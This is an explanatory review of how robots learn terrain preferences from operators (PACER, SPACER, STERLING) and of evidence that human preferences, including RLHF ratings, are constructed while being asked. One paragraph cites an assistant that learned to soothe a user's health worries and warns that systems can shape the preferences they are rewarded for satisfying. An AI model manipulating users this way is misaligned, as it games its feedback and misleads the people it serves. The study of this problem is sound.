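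This score penalises both unnecessary questions and overconfidence, but it counts every obstacle equally. For a delivery robot, failing to ask about a frozen pond is much worse than failing to ask about pebbles. A threshold based on possible harm would suit the robot better, and *Lε* roughly provides one in the theory.

### Taking new instructions

An operator who expects the robot to meet new terrain can give it new preferences before it sets out. With PATERN or STERLING, this means retraining at least part of the system. PACER, the later terrain system by Mao and colleagues, takes the preferences as input, along with an image of the surroundings as if seen from above. The operator supplies three pairs of small terrain pictures, with the preferred one first in each pair, and a neural network produces a map of how strongly the robot should avoid each area. The terrain can be new to the network,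 and the operator doesn't have to name it.

Mao and colleagues trained the network in three phases. They first used campus images with one sensible ranking, from concrete at the top to bushes at the bottom. They then shuffled the ranking, so that the network had to use the pairs. Finally, they replaced some of the terrain in the images with artificial textures, so that the network had to match unfamiliar surfaces to the pictures.

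They tested the result by planning routes over aerial maps, some of the campus and some of unfamiliar places around the world. The table shows how much of each route crossed the most and least preferred kinds of terrain. "Irrelevant preferences" means the three pairs showed terrain not found in the area.

| Area | Method | Most preferred | Least preferred |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar | PACER, relevant preferences | 73.83% | 6.47% |
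| Familiar | PACER, irrelevant preferences | 67.97% | 16.15% |
| Familiar | STERLING | 74.72% | 6.63% |
| Familiar | Terrain classifier | 65.86% | 12.69% |
| Familiar | Correct terrain costs | 82.82% | 3.49% |
| Unfamiliar | PACER, relevant preferences | 81.85% | 10.15% |
| Unfamiliar | PACER, irrelevant preferences | 53.83% | 43.97% |
| Unfamiliar | STERLING | 61.39% | 26.86% |
| Unfamiliar | Correct terrain costs | 91.85% | 2.13% |

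PACER had little advantage over STERLING in familiar areas. In unfamiliar ones, the share of high-cost terrain was 43.97% for PACER without relevant pairs, 26.86% for STERLING, and 10.15% for PACER with three relevant pairs. PACER cannot detect when its instructions don't cover the terrain in front of it, and still produces a cost map. It would therefore work better alongside a system that recognises unfamiliar terrain and asks the operator for a new pair.

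The network's ability to take instructions also depended on training. After the first phase, it followed the usual ranking well in familiar areas, with 2.32% of its routes on the worst terrain. When the researchers reversed every preference, that figure rose to 60.48%, because the network kept following the ranking it had learned. After all three phases, it was slightly worse at following the usual ranking (4.91%) but much better at following the reversed one (8.46%).

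Mao and colleagues then ran twenty trials on a wheeled robot, five at each of four places on campus. A trial succeeded if the robot reached its goal without crossing undesirable ground or needing help. PACER succeeded 19 times, the classifier 12 times and STERLING 6 times. New instructions may not explain much of this difference, because all the trials used ordinary preferences and the robot often failed under STERLING by clipping the edge of the wrong surface. STERLING scores whole patches of ground, so a patch that is half pavement and half grass gets a score between the two. PACER's finer map avoids that problem whatever the preferences are.

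A set of pairs still doesn't show how strongly the operator feels. SPACER, which Mao and colleagues published in November 2025, accepts any number of pairs and a strength *α* between 0 and 1 for each. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn a strength into a difference in cost:

$$\text{cost}_{\text{worse}} - \text{cost}_{\text{better}} = \ln\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

A strength of 0.2 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4, and a strength of 0.8 to about 2.2. The operator can therefore tell the robot that grass is slightly worse than concrete and loose rock much worse. The costs are correct only relative to one another, so someone still has to weigh them against distance, as with PATERN.

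On five of seven aerial maps, SPACER's routes had lower regret under the operator's true costs than routes from PACER and two methods based on terrain names. PACER did better on the other two, with regrets of 6.8 and 7.7 against SPACER's 25.5 and 16.2. Mao and colleagues attribute this to chance variation between environments rather than a systematic weakness, but seven maps are too few to be sure.

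They also describe the strength as how certain the operator is, which is not quite the same as how much the operator cares. An operator may be completely certain of a very slight preference for concrete over pebbles. If they enter a high strength to express that certainty, the robot will take long detours to avoid the pebbles.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

These methods all assume there is something definite to find out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a true reward, Plaut and colleagues a mentor with a fixed policy, and Mao and colleagues a hidden human cost function. But an operator who has never thought about pebble paving may have no settled preference until the robot asks.

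*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews psychological evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering a question. Slovic illustrates this with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the third umpire best describes many human preferences.

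People reverse their preferences when researchers ask for them in a different way. In one experiment at a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and when the gamblers had to pick one, they split about evenly. But of those who picked the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price to sell the riskier one than the safer one. People setting a price seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the odds.

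Some economists suspected a flaw in the experiments. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible explanations and designed a study to discredit the result, but the preference reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets where people made the same kind of decision repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. This suggests that preferences can become stable with experience, but few operators will have had much practice at ranking paving.

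The same problem could affect the questions a robot asks. Slovic describes a study of two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. Likewise, an operator might choose the route that spares the lawn but, when asked how many minutes of delay a spared lawn is worth, give a figure that favours the shortcut. PACER uses choices and SPACER uses strength of preference, so the two systems could learn different preferences from the same person.

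*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability in the kind of ratings that developers use for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor that differed only in wording. Most ratings were steadier. When the same person rated equivalent requests, 70.8% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

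The researchers distinguish constructed preferences, which contain some information about what matters to a person, from non-attitudes, which are answers that contain none because the person has no preference. They examined 44 cases in which one person's ratings of identical material differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These figures are rough because the researchers had to judge whether the material gave people anything to have a preference about.

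Averaging over many people doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The less consistent raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent ones, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether a model trained on the remaining ratings would be better. They suggest repeating some questions, varying the wording and checking whether the answers agree. These checks can't detect a rater who consistently interprets a question in an unexpected way, such as by taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

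Asking can also change what people want later. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) discusses choice blindness, in which people accept a choice they didn't make as their own. In earlier studies, researchers asked people to choose between faces and secretly switched their choices, which influenced the faces they chose afterwards. Secretly reversing people's answers about politics also shifted how they intended to vote. If a robot misrecorded its operator's answer about pebbles and read it back, the operator might therefore come to prefer what the robot recorded.

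Some researchers influence people's answers on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing only the wording of a question can make people's choices fit the mathematical model that a learning algorithm assumes, which helps the algorithm learn a better reward function. This is reasonable if the wording helps people express what they already care about. But *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a system which helps form preferences also helps produce the signal it is supposed to satisfy. Users' satisfaction would then be poor evidence that the system had respected their wishes, as with the assistant that learned to soothe Alice's worries about her health.

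If preferences are constructed, asking about them is more like helping someone make a decision than taking a measurement. Slovic and two colleagues advised designers of environmental surveys to act as "architects, working to build a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists uncovering one. Slovic also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that doctors help construct patients' preferences when they inform them about treatments. MacLean concludes that doctors should do this consciously, in a longer conversation than usual, and without dominating the patient.

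A robot could do something similar by showing the operator both routes, with the delay and the likely damage, and asking about important cases in more than one way. Even if the operator had no preference beforehand, their answer would be a decision by the person with the authority to make it. The robot would also stay off the ice while the operator decided.

The guarantees from Plaut and colleagues would apply only once the operator's answers had become consistent, because the proofs require the mentor to do the same thing in the same situation every time. Until then, the robot should be careful about extending an answer to other cases, since the answer may depend on details of the question. If the operator approved the pebble path from a photograph taken on a dry day, the robot should probably ask again when it rains.
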